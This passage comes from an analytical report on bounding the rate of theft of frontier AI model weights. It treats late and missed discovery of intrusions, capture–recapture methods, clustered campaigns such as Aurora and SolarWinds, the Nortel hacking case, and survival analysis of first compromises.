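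An analyst who estimates F from dwell times alone therefore assumes that victims announce an intrusion as soon as they find it. That assumption may be accurate enough for an insurer whose policy requires the developer to report thefts. A researcher who relies on public sources has to add the disclosure delay to the dwell time, and there is much less data on disclosure delays.

### Where the correction fails

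The correction is least reliable for the newest periods. With a mean delay of two years, only 4% of intrusions are discovered within a month. One theft discovered in the month it happened would imply about 25 thefts that month, while discovering none would give almost no information about the number. Even for ordinary data breaches, only 71 of the 146 that Xu and colleagues count for November 2022 were public by the end of December. The analyst can leave out the latest months or include them with their small effective exposure, but neither option gives meaningful information about the current rate.

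Changing delays are a more serious problem, because F always comes from older cases. In the same data, companies reported 5 of January 2022's 91 breaches within the month, compared with 155 of December's 272. An analyst who applied January's rate to December would have estimated about 2,800 breaches, ten times the true number. This shift toward faster reporting may also explain much of the chain ladder's poor result.

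Detection delays at AI developers could be getting shorter or longer. Better monitoring would shorten them, so an analyst using old figures would overestimate how many thefts remain hidden. If intruders moved to unmonitored devices, the delays would lengthen and the same figures would make the bound too low. With no thefts of weights to measure, the analyst cannot tell which change is larger. It is safer to report the bound for several delays, such as 0.20 for one year and 0.26 for two, than to choose one delay and present it as a measurement.

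No version of the correction can account for intrusions that nobody ever finds. The AIDS method and the chain ladder both estimate what share of the cases found within the longest delay in the data are found early. In the invented example, the longest delay was two years after the year of entry, so the estimate of 99 intrusions for 2026 leaves out any that would take longer to find. The exponential curve assumes that every intrusion is eventually found. That assumption would have been wrong for NXP if, as SC Media suggests, nobody would have detected the intrusion there without the one at Transavia.

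## Are the most capable intruders missing from the data?

The correction for late discovery assumes that somebody eventually finds every intrusion. But the most skilled intruders are both the most likely to get in and the least likely to be found. An intelligence service with a hundred specialists can use a weakness nobody else knows about and remove its traces, while an amateur who got as far would probably set off an alarm.

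Statisticians call this informative censoring, meaning that cases are missing for a reason related to the quantity being estimated. For example, if patients leave a drug trial because they are getting worse, the drug looks better than it is.

Suppose two groups of state hackers try equally often to steal a developer's weights (the numbers are invented):

| | Less capable group | Most capable group | Both |
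|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per firm-year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Thefts per firm-year | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Share of thefts ever discovered | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Known thefts per firm-year | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The most capable group commits six times as many thefts as the less capable group but accounts for fewer of the known ones. If the developers improved their security enough to stop the less capable group completely, known thefts would fall by 57% but actual thefts by only 14%.

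### Late and never

The detection probability, d, is the share of compromises that anyone ever discovers. In the previous section, the chance of discovery rose towards 100% over time. Here it rises only towards d, so we also multiply the effective exposure by d.

With a mean delay of two years, the running example had 11.4 effective firm-years and a bound of 0.26. If half of all thefts are never discovered, the effective exposure falls to 5.7 firm-years and the bound rises to 0.53. Waiting allows time for late discoveries, but the effective exposure from these 20 firm-years can never exceed ten, so the bound can't fall below 0.30.

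### Two unknowns and one record

Leave the delays aside and suppose that each theft has the same independent chance d of discovery. Known thefts then follow a Poisson process with rate λd, and the chance of a clean record is

P(no known theft) = e^(−λdT)

The public record lets us estimate only the product of the theft rate and the probability of detection. A rate of 0.02 with every theft discovered predicts the same record as a rate of 0.20 with one theft in ten discovered. More years of data would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate the two factors.

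An analyst who wants a bound on λ therefore has to supply d:

| Detection probability d | Upper bound per firm-year | One firm, one year | At least one of five firms, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 53% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 78% | 99.9% |

At d = 0.1, the record can't rule out 30 thefts in 20 firm-years. That doesn't make 30 thefts likely, but an analyst who thinks the number is absurd needs other evidence to reject it.

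A single d also hides the difference between intruders. With detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for the two groups, and rates λ₁ and λ₂, the chance of a clean record is

e^(−20 × (0.8λ₁ + 0.1λ₂)) = e^(−(16λ₁ + 2λ₂))

The same 20 firm-years count as 16 for the less capable group and two for the most capable one. If the less capable group stole weights at a rate of 0.10 per firm-year, there would be only a 20% chance that no thefts would be known. For the most capable group, that chance would be 82% at the same rate and 37% at a rate of 0.50. Taking each group alone, the upper bounds on the rate are 0.19 for the less capable group and 1.5 for the most capable one.

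Suppose a Bayesian starts with the constrained prior from the second view, which has a mean of 0.02 for each group. Their estimate falls to 0.012 for the less capable group but only to 0.0185 for the most capable, because the latter comes almost entirely from the prior.

### Counting what nobody has seen

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed with a method called capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For intrusions, the two catches could be the cases that victims found and the cases that intelligence agencies found. If victims found n₁, agencies found n₂ and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

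N = n₁ × n₂/m

If one list has 30 cases, the other has 20 and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 60. The two lists together contain 40 different cases, which would leave 20 undiscovered.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. Neither is likely here. When an agency warns a victim, or a security firm publishes the traces an intruder leaves, one discovery leads to another, which increases the overlap between the lists and lowers the estimated total.

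Differences in detectability have the same effect. If each discoverer has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 easy intrusions and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones, each list would contain about 90 cases, with 65 on both. The formula would give a total of about 125, which implies that about ten intrusions are undiscovered, when the actual number undiscovered is about 85. The easy cases dominate both lists, and their large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

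Cases that appear on only one of six lists suggest that others appear on none, but even six lists may not show how many. Link's *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) showed that reasonable models can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples can't settle which model is right. His *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (2004) gives worked examples. In one, with six rounds of trapping, two different assumptions about how catchability varies between animals predict exactly the same pattern of captures, but for every 100 animals seen, one implies 22 unseen and the other 15. In another, with five rounds, two standard models predict nearly the same captures but imply 83 and 156 unseen.

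If some animals can't be caught by any trap, the population could be any size and the captures would be the same. Ecologists usually answer that they are estimating only the observable part of the population. An analyst of weight theft can't limit the estimate this way, because the unobservable part may contain the most capable intruders. Excluding uncatchable animals isn't enough anyway, because the problem remains in Link's first example, where every animal has at least a 5% chance of capture.

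Other statisticians have shown that part of the method still works. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives a general criterion for when the data determine how detectability varies, which helps an analyst who already has grounds for choosing a family of models. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one form of the estimate converges to the sharpest lower bound the data allow on the undetected share. A lower bound could prove that many intrusions remain hidden, but a security team needs an upper bound to know how bad things might be. Analysts can't apply the method to the five developers, because both lists are empty.

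### Modelling the missing cases

A selection model describes how thefts arise and, separately, how the chance of discovery depends on the kind of theft. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. For thefts, the second part might be

ln(d/(1 − d)) = a − b × s

where s is 0 for the less capable group and 1 for the most capable. Setting a to 1.4 and b to 3.6 gives the detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. But an analyst can't estimate b from discovered thefts alone, because it depends on how many skilled intruders nobody discovered. What would help is something that changes the chance of discovery without changing the chance of theft. If a regulator picked developers at random for a thorough forensic search, comparing them with the others would show how much ordinary monitoring misses, though not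 what the search misses too.

A pattern-mixture model treats known and hidden thefts separately and links them with an explicit assumption. The total rate is the sum of their rates. In the running example, the rate of known thefts is at most 0.15, but the rate of hidden thefts has no bound. An analyst who assumes four hidden thefts for every known one gets a bound of 0.75 on the total, the same as with d = 0.2. This doesn't improve the arithmetic, but a former intelligence officer can argue about that ratio more easily than about a coefficient of 3.6.

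Charles Manski, another economist, proposed first working out what can be concluded from the data with no assumption about the missing cases, then adding assumptions one at a time. A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. With no assumption about detection, the share of the 20 firm-years that contained a theft could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Suppose investigators had searched eight of those firm-years thoroughly enough to find any theft, and found none. The share with a theft could then be at most 12 out of 20, or 60%. If they had chosen those eight because they looked the most suspicious, and suspicion is a fair guide to theft, the other 12 should be no more likely to have had one. The ordinary zero-event bound for eight firm-years, 0.37, would then cover all 20. Readers who doubt that suspicion is a fair guide can still use the 60% limit.

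A less ambitious option is a sensitivity analysis over d, like the one over priors in the second view. In the fifth view, a developer did better with the larger of two security budgets if the annual probability of theft was above 2.5%. Suppose its analyst takes a prior mean of 0.02 from known intrusions at comparable firms. That figure omits those firms' hidden intrusions, so it must also be divided by d. If d is the same for both groups of firms, the posterior annual probability is 1.1% at d = 1 and 5.1% at d = 0.2, and it exceeds 2.5% when d is below about 0.43. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether it discovers more or less than about 43% of thefts. This assumes that a hidden theft does as much damage as a discovered one.

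### Evidence on detection

The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which a friendly team breaks in without warning and records whether anyone notices. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, ran one against a large federal agency in 2023. Its team imitated a state's hackers, gained full control of the main network and crossed into another organisation's network. It then switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention, and left the system logs intact. After five months the defenders were still not actively investigating the operation, so the team told them about it and worked with them for another three months.

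The failure was partly organisational. Security software had caught several of the team's tools, including the first malicious file, but the staff didn't always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security centre knowing. CISA also found that the defenders were used to catching their own internal test teams, whose methods they knew. A developer that measures d with the same testers every year could therefore get an estimate that is too favourable.

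We can infer little about d in general from one undetected intrusion. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, it rules out only values above 0.95, while ten in a row would rule out values above 0.26. Five months is also too short to distinguish late discovery from no discovery. If every intrusion were eventually discovered, after two years on average, an intruder would still have an 81% chance of going undetected for five months. An exercise also measures d only for intruders the test team can imitate, and no test team can match a leading state's top-priority operation.

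In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim found the first evidence 52% of the time, an outsider raised the alarm 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves 14% of the time. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, outsiders were first in 40%. Some of those victims would have noticed later on their own, so victims' own monitoring would have missed at most 40% of these cases. That figure doesn't limit how many intrusions went undetected by everyone. The shares also can't be used in a capture–recapture estimate, because each case is recorded only under whoever found it first.

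It is unclear whether AI developers do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where participants pointed to the developers' limited internal visibility. The participants considered it unacceptable, for assets this important, to rely on finding intrusions afterwards or hearing about them from others.

### Nortel

The hacking of Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, shows how long a large theft can stay out of the public record. Hackers had been in its networks since at least 2000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nortel Penetrated by Hackers Since at Least 2000*. In 2004 Brian Shields, a security adviser at the company, found that someone was downloading documents using the passwords of seven executives. He counted 1,488 stolen documents, according to Global News' *Inside the Chinese military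 attack on Nortel* (2020). The hackers took 779 of them through the chief executive's account in seven hours one Saturday.

Nortel changed the seven passwords and did little else. Five years later, Shields found that spyware on laptops was still sending emails and other material to servers near Beijing, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012). *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012) reports that the spyware was hidden so well that the company took years to work out the extent of the intrusion. The public learned of the intrusion in February 2012, three years after Nortel went bankrupt, when Shields told his story to the Wall Street Journal.

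Canadian intelligence may have noticed the intrusion at Nortel before the company did. Pixel Envy's *The Collapse of Nortel and the Rise of Huawei* quotes a Bloomberg report in which a former Canadian intelligence official says that his service saw unusual traffic in the late 1990s and warned Nortel's executives, but that they did nothing.

The Nortel case still might not enter the running example's count if it happened to an AI developer. The Bloomberg report says nobody knows who hacked Nortel. Shields blames the Chinese government, which denied involvement, and Route Fifty quotes a security consultant who warned against assuming the hackers were Chinese. Before a theft by a state can be counted as confirmed, someone must find the intrusion, establish what the intruder copied and trace the theft to a government. If each step succeeded 60% of the time, d would be 0.22. The second step can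 fail even when the intrusion is discovered promptly, because some intruders wipe the logs. Mandiant warns that victims may then have to assume the worst about what they lost.

We can't estimate d from the Nortel case, because it is one of the discovered cases. But it does show that four years can pass without a known intrusion even though a theft began in the first year. According to IEEE Spectrum, other organisations had probably been penetrated for as long and still didn't know.

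### Whether hidden thefts make the rate meaningless

Some analysts conclude that a rate of compromise is meaningless when the share of intrusions that go undetected is unknown. They argue that d, the share that is detected, is lowest for the intruders who matter most and cannot be measured, so dividing by d only replaces one unknown with another. This is close to right for the most capable states, because at d = 0.1, 20 firm-years of observation provide only as much evidence as two with perfect detection, and they provide even less at lower values of d.

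That concern is a less convincing reason to discard the record. The bound of 0.15 holds for discovered thefts whatever the value of d, which is enough for some users. An insurer pays when a client discovers a theft and makes a claim, so its expected payout depends on λd. It can set a premium without knowing how many thefts stay hidden, though it must still allow for late claims. The bound is not enough for a government worried that a rival will gain a lead through theft, because undiscovered thefts can harm it as much as discovered ones.

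Others argue that d can't stay low for long, because using stolen assets eventually reveals the theft. A company that steals a design will sell something built from it. Nortel's case offers some support. According to a press report quoted in Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*, Nortel noticed imitations of its products in Asian markets. An industry veteran recalled that by 2004 many people could see that Huawei, a Chinese competitor, was copying Nortel's hardware and even its instruction manuals. Huawei denies ever stealing Nortel's technology.

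But the imitations don't show that hacking was the source, because anyone who can buy a product can take it apart and copy it. Nortel investigators told Global News that a company linked to Huawei had once returned expensive equipment for a refund after taking it completely apart. Nortel's collapse doesn't settle the matter either, because its cause is disputed. Shields believes that the theft helped Huawei to underbid and replace Nortel, while a 2014 University of Ottawa study attributed the collapse to poor management and found no evidence that espionage had contributed.

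AI models raise the same difficulty. If a foreign model answered questions much as Claude does, its maker might have stolen Claude's weights, but might equally have trained the model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. A state can also run a stolen model on secret servers and never sell access to it. The argument works better for thieves who publish or sell what they take, as the online leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights suggest.

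If thieves' use of what they stole revealed only 30% of the thefts that would otherwise stay hidden, a d of 0.1 would become 0.37 and the bound would fall from 1.5 to 0.40. Anyone who relies on this argument should therefore say what share of thefts they expect use to reveal, and how soon.

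## Do intrusions come in clusters?

The corrections for late and missed discovery still assume that each developer's record is separate evidence. But if one operation can compromise several developers at once, five records with no known intrusions may provide little more evidence than one.

In a Poisson process with a fixed rate, the variance of a count equals its mean. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed, and counts of cyber incidents usually are. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) reports 366 weekly counts of cyber events, with a variance 15.29 times the mean.

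### Two sources of extra variation

*Negative Binomial Process Count and Mixture Modeling* (2012) attributes overdispersion to differences between individuals and to dependence between events. For AI developers, the differences mean that some firms are easier to break into than others, and the dependence includes campaigns that hit many firms.

Only campaigns make the firms' records depend on each other. If a state gets into one developer through a supplier's software, every other developer that uses the software is in more danger that month. Suppose instead that the firms differ only in their rates, with one weak developer at 0.21 and four strong ones at 0.01, as before. Their individual counts will vary more than a single shared rate would predict, but a theft at the weak firm doesn't raise the others' risk, although it may change an analyst's estimate of that risk, which is how pooling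 works.

### Three models

The negative binomial model multiplies the rate by a random factor, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) sets out this construction. A count with mean μ then has variance μ + vμ². If all the firms share one multiplier throughout the record, the chance of no theft in T firm-years is

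P(no theft) = (1 + vλT)^(−1/v)

where λ is now the mean rate. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (2019) found that a negative binomial model fitted its intrusion counts better than a Poisson model. It was still not a close fit, with an estimated dispersion of 3.04 when a good fit would give about 1.

We couldn't tell from a good fit whether the firms share a multiplier, because each firm's count has the same distribution either way. But in the running example with v = 1, the 95% upper bound on the mean rate is 0.21 if each developer has its own multiplier and 0.95 if all five share one.

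A common-shock model gives each firm its own Poisson process and adds a shared one for events that hit all of them. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) describes an insurance pool whose members face the same shocks with different exposures, so one event can cost some members more than others.

In the third model, the Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

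λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m × e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the baseline rate, the sum runs over the times Tᵢ of past events, m is the jump in the rate after each event, and δ is how fast the jump fades. Each event directly triggers n = m/δ others on average. If n is below 1, the long-run rate is λ₀/(1 − n).

A common shock represents what Awiszus and colleagues call systematic risk, which comes from a weakness that many firms share. A Hawkes process represents what they call systemic risk, which spreads from one firm to another.

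### What the breach data show

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fits a Hawkes process to the 2,528 attacks of 2021 in Hackmageddon, a database of notable attacks compiled from public reports. The fit uses records back to 2018. The baseline was 2.7 attacks a day, m was 0.92 and δ was 1.50, so n was 0.61. Taken literally, this means that earlier attacks triggered 61% of the attacks.

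They then let newly published software vulnerabilities raise the rate too, using 17,829 from an American government database, and n fell to 0.36. Much of what had looked like contagion was probably many attackers responding to the same news. In a test on simulated data, a model that ignored outside events also overestimated n. The true value was 0.71, but the model estimated 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit.

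Even an n of 0.36 may have little bearing on espionage. In that fit, the extra risk after an attack halves in about nine hours, but a state may work through its targets over months.

Gouriéroux and Lu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes*, studied whether breaches in different sectors occur in the same week. They used American breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse over 772 weeks, from January 2005 to October 2019. For each week, they noted which of 20 combinations of sector and breach type had at least one breach. On average, 5.4 of the 20 combinations did.

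Their preferred model allowed the probability of each combination to change over the years. Under this model, the variance of the weekly number was 3.74, which is 33.4% higher than the 2.81 expected if the combinations were independent. The increase came from small positive correlations in most of the 190 pairs. Within a given week, the highest average correlation for any pair was 0.07. Hacking and accidental disclosure in the medical sector had a correlation of 0.45 over the whole period, but mostly because both changed in frequency over the same years.

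The average correlation across those pairs was about 0.016. If intrusions at five developers were correlated that weakly, the variance of their combined count would be only 6% higher than if they were independent, and clustering would hardly matter. But intrusions at developers are probably more correlated than those at schools and hospitals, because developers attract the same spies and buy from some of the same suppliers.

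Dates can also create false clusters. In the breach data used by *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021), 232 days had two incidents, 52 had three and 35 had more. The paper treated incidents on the same day as separate events and gave each a random time of day. Some of them may have shared a cause, while others may only have become public on the same day. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) notes that breaches can enter a database in batches.

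### Counting Aurora and SolarWinds

In January 2010 Google disclosed that intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property in the attack now known as Operation Aurora. Google said the attack had also hit at least 20 other large companies (Krebs on Security, *Hack Against Google Prompts Search Giant to Stop Censoring Chinese Search Results*, 2010), including internet, finance, technology, media and chemical firms (statement reproduced in History of Information, *Google's Computers in China Come Under Attack*). An expert quoted by The Washington Times (2010) spoke of "30 or so" coordinated attacks. Dark Reading's *Confirmation?* names Adobe, Juniper Networks and Rackspace among the targets, and Intel as a possible one.

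These are counts of targets, and far fewer firms may have lost anything valuable. Harvard's *Aurora* reports that the security company McAfee thought the main goal was to reach source code, but an attempt to reach source code may not end in theft. An analyst counting thefts of technical secrets could therefore record one, for Google, or as many as 30.

Possible counts for the SolarWinds campaign vary even more widely. In 2020, hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update. In February 2021 the White House said that the hackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. An analyst could count one campaign, about 109 organisations that were exploited further, or up to 18,000 that installed the backdoor.

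Wheatley and colleagues say that a breach at a shared supplier can count as one event or as a set of dependent events, and they consider the second description richer. An analyst needs to count both the firms breached and the campaigns responsible, because the number of firms determines the average rate and the number of campaigns determines how uncertain that rate is.

Suppose 500 large peer companies are observed for ten years, and the only known thefts are at 21 of them, all in one campaign like Aurora. The crude rate is 21/5,000, or 0.0042 per firm-year. If the 21 thefts were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.006. But there was only one campaign, and Garwood's 95% upper limit on the expected number of events is 4.74 when one is observed. If every campaign hits 21 firms, the upper bound on the rate is 4.74 × 21/5,000, or 0.020. An analyst who pools these peers with AI developers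 and treats the thefts as independent would be far too confident in the peers' rate.

### How much five quiet records are worth

Suppose every campaign against the five developers hits all of them. Their records are then identical, so the 20 firm-years provide only four years of independent evidence. The chance of a clean record is e^(−4λ), and the upper bound on λ rises from 0.15 to 2.996/4, or about 0.75.

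Clustering may be only partial. If a share s of each developer's rate comes from campaigns that hit all five, and the rest from separate attacks, the group suffers 5(1 − s)λ separate attacks and sλ campaigns a year. Over four years, that adds up to

(20 − 16s) × λ

and 20 − 16s is the effective exposure in firm-years. The table also includes campaigns that each have an independent 50% chance of getting into any given developer, and multipliers shared across all five developers and all four years. The probabilities in the last two rows are for a future year with a newly drawn multiplier.

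| Assumption | Effective firm-years | Upper bound per firm-year | One firm, one year | At least one of five firms, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thefts | 20 | 0.15 | 14% | 53% |
| Half the rate from campaigns that hit all five | 12 | 0.25 | 22% | 53% |
| Campaigns only, 50% chance of entering each developer | 7.8 | 0.39 | 32% | 53% |
| Campaigns only, every one hits all five | 4 | 0.75 | 53% | 53% |
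| Shared multiplier, variance 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.35 | 27% | 71% |
| Shared multiplier, variance 1 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 49% | 83% |

In the first four rows, the bound for the group stays at 53%, because the group has had four years without a theft, whatever the pattern of attacks. A government worried about a theft from any developer can use that figure without knowing how clustered the attacks are. An insurer with one client needs to know, because the bound for a single developer ranges from 14% to 53% depending on the clustering.

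The shared multiplier raises the bound further because it allows all four years to have been unusually quiet. At a mean rate of 0.95 thefts per firm-year, we would expect 19 thefts in 20 firm-years. The chance of seeing none would be six in a billion under a Poisson process, but 5% with a shared multiplier of variance 1, because the multiplier is sometimes close to zero.

How long a multiplier lasts therefore matters as much as its variance. If the developers get a new multiplier each year, four quiet years would require four low multipliers in a row, and the bound at variance 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.22. If one multiplier lasts indefinitely, the next year will be like the last four, and the ordinary bound of 0.15 still applies to the current rate. The bound of 0.95 applies to an average over conditions that the developers may not have experienced yet.

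A Hawkes process creates a similar problem for a different reason. If no earlier attack is still raising the rate when the record begins, nothing can trigger further thefts until the first one occurs, so a record with no thefts limits only the baseline rate. If the baseline is at most 0.15, the long-run rate could be as high as 0.23 with an n of 0.36, or 0.38 with an n of 0.61. Both values of n come from ordinary attacks, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

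Clustering can also make thefts easier to discover, because a campaign with five victims gives five firms a chance to notice it. Suppose each victim independently has a 20% chance of ever discovering the theft, and a discovery by any of them reveals the whole campaign. The chance that a campaign against all five is discovered is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The effective exposure is 4 × 0.67, or 2.7 firm-years, and the bound is 1.1. Multiplying the four campaign-years by 20% instead would give a bound of 3.7. But if the same technique hides the intruder from all five firms, their chances of discovery aren't independent, and 3.7 may be closer to the right bound.

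### The effect on forecasts

At a mean rate of 0.05 thefts a year, each developer has a 4.9% chance of a theft each year, whether or not thefts cluster. If thefts at the five developers are independent, the chance of at least one is 22% a year, and the chance that all five lose their weights is about three in ten million. If a theft at one always comes with thefts at the other four, there is a 5% chance each year that all five lose their weights and a 95% chance that none does.

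Clustering is better for a government that would suffer most of the harm from the first theft, because it lowers the annual chance of any theft from 22% to 5%. It is worse for an insurer that has sold each of the five developers a $100 million policy, even though the expected payout is about $24 million a year in both cases. If thefts are independent, reserves of $200 million would be enough in 99.9% of years. With full clustering, the insurer would owe $500 million in about one year in 20.

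Clustering also weakens the effect of the record on a Bayesian estimate. At a rate of 0.05, the chance of four quiet years rises from 37% with independent thefts to 82% with full clustering. The constrained prior, which has a mean of 0.02, gives a posterior mean of 0.011 with independent thefts and 0.017 with full clustering.

Milder dependence can affect forecasts much less than it affects bounds. At the same mean rate of 0.05, a shared multiplier with variance 1, drawn anew for the year, lowers the chance of at least one theft only from 22% to 20%. The chance that all five developers are hit is still about two in 100,000.

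### What AI developers share

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft, while Google and Meta run largely on their own data centres. A break-in at one cloud provider could therefore threaten the weights of several developers, but probably not all five. Intruders have also reached the Slack messages of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A weakness in Slack itself could expose both companies at once, but it would expose messages rather than weights, so shared office software matters more when counting stolen secrets than when counting stolen weights.

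Intruders often get in through suppliers. Wheatley and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 44% of 600 firms had at some point suffered a significant breach because of a supplier. That figure doesn't measure how often one supplier's breach reached several clients.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists possible shared sources of loss that are more specific to AI, including poisoned data that corrupts every developer's training and flaws in widely used standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools. A new model's capabilities could also raise the risk for everyone, even if the model has no flaw. The paper notes that rapid updates offset some of this risk because they leave less time for a shared weakness to accumulate victims.

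Developers could also be attacked together without sharing any software. A state that wants frontier weights may try all five developers, using a different method for each. In the SolarWinds attack, the hackers chose which victims to pursue, and they further exploited only about 0.6% of the organisations that had installed the backdoor. AI developers might be among the top targets today, so that percentage would be a poor estimate of their risk.

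### Measuring the dependence

Insurers currently have to rely on assumptions about much of this dependence. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) sets plausible correlations between cloud providers because historical data on outages are scarce, and warns that the values are not estimates. It cites Böhme and Kataria, who found that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated. This suggests that any adjustment to a model that assumes independence should add positive correlation, but it doesn't show how much to add.

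Failed attempts to steal weights might show how far developers' defences fail together, which thefts can't show while the count is zero. For each campaign, the developers would need to record which of them it targeted, which it entered and what it reached, with the date of each step. If ten campaigns each targeted all five developers, and together they entered 20 of the 50 possible targets, the average chance of entry would be 40%. Finding all 20 entries in four campaigns would suggest that the defences tend to fail together, more than finding them spread across all ten would.

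The developers would have to share this information, because no single developer can see a whole campaign. The records should include campaigns that failed to breach any developer, and the analyst should account for large campaigns being easier to discover than small ones. A list of each developer's suppliers, showing which can reach systems that hold weights, would help distinguish shared weaknesses from shared attackers. Even with good records, evidence would accumulate slowly, because a campaign that hits five developers counts as only one observation.

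## Does the rate change over time?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a developer was as likely to have its weights stolen in 2023 as in 2026, and that the same rate will apply in 2027. If the rate has been rising, a clean record from 2023 is weak evidence about 2027.

Survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to happen, allows the risk to change over time. Its name comes from medicine, but *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that economists use the same methods to study how many weeks people stay unemployed. Here the event is a firm's first known compromise.

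### Hazard, survival and the clock

The hazard, h(t), is the rate of first compromise at time t among firms not yet known to be compromised. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of firms that reach time t without a known compromise. If H(t) is the hazard added up from time 0 to time t, then

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

With a constant hazard λ, H(t) is λt and the formula is the Poisson one again.

The analyst has to choose a date from which to measure each firm's age. Measuring from its founding would make Meta almost 20 years older than xAI, although for most of that time Meta had no frontier model to steal. For thefts of weights, the date of a firm's first frontier model is a better starting point. The best might be the day a foreign intelligence service first took an interest in the firm, but only the service knows that date. Some changes in risk don't depend on a firm's age. When attackers get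 better tools, every developer becomes easier to compromise at the same time, so this kind of change is best measured by calendar date.

### A survival curve for eight firms

Suppose an analyst tracks eight firms, each starting from its first frontier model. Three have a known theft, in years 3, 5 and 8. Two drop out of the study in years 4 and 6 with no known theft, perhaps because rivals bought them. The other three still have no known theft after ten years.

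The Kaplan–Meier method, which *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) applies to patients, estimates the survival curve without assuming how the hazard changes over time. At each time a theft occurs, the analyst divides the number of thefts by the number of firms still at risk just beforehand and subtracts the result from 1. The analyst then multiplies these values up to a given date to get the curve's height at that date.

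| Year of theft | Firms at risk | Share that avoid a theft | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 8 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.547 |

The firm that left in year 4 is one of the eight at risk in year 3 but not one of the six at risk in year 5. The estimated chance of ten years without a known theft is 54.7%. Dividing the five firms that had no known theft by all eight gives 62.5%, which is too high because two of those five were observed for less than ten years.

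The crude rate is three thefts in 56 firm-years, or 0.054 per firm-year. At a constant hazard of that size, ten-year survival would be 58.5%, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. But with so few firms, a standard 95% interval for ten-year survival runs from about 14% to 83%.

The Kaplan–Meier curve for the five AI developers is flat at 100% because there are no thefts to lower it, so it can't show whether the hazard is rising or falling.

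### Giving the hazard a shape

A piecewise-constant model splits time into periods and gives each its own rate. In the invented cohort, the first five years have two thefts in 37 firm-years, a rate of 0.054 per firm-year, and the next five have one in 19, or 0.053. These data are consistent with a constant hazard, but also with a rise of more than fourfold, because Garwood's upper limit for one event gives a rate of 0.25 in the later period.

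The Weibull model uses a smooth curve instead:

h(t) = (k/θ) × (t/θ)^(k−1)

where θ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 2, it rises in proportion to time.

Analysts can also let the hazard depend on a firm's traits. The Cox model, which *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) describes in a study of failing companies, multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each trait. With enough thefts, analysts could use it to estimate how much a higher security level lowers the hazard, without having to specify how the baseline changes over time.

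### Which firms the analyst watches

Firms often enter observation late. Suppose the analyst began watching the three ten-year firms only in year 6, and would have left out any firm robbed before then. A theft in their first six years would have kept these firms out of the cohort, so those years are not evidence of safety, and the firms should be counted as at risk only from year 6. Survival then falls from 0.547 to 0.40, and the crude rate rises to three thefts in 38 firm-years, or 0.079 per firm-year.

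Choosing firms because they were breached is worse. An analyst who studied only the three robbed firms would find three thefts in 16 firm-years, a rate of 0.19 per firm-year, and a survival curve that reaches zero in year 8.

The first known compromise may also not be the first. If the theft recorded in year 8 had a discovery delay of six years, as at NXP, it happened in year 2. All three thefts would then fall in the first five years, so a hazard that looked constant would have been falling. Changing delays can also distort the trend across a whole industry. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study of thousands of American breach notifications, which found that the time between attack and report lengthened significantly after 2017. Longer delays like these make recent years look safer in the data than they were.

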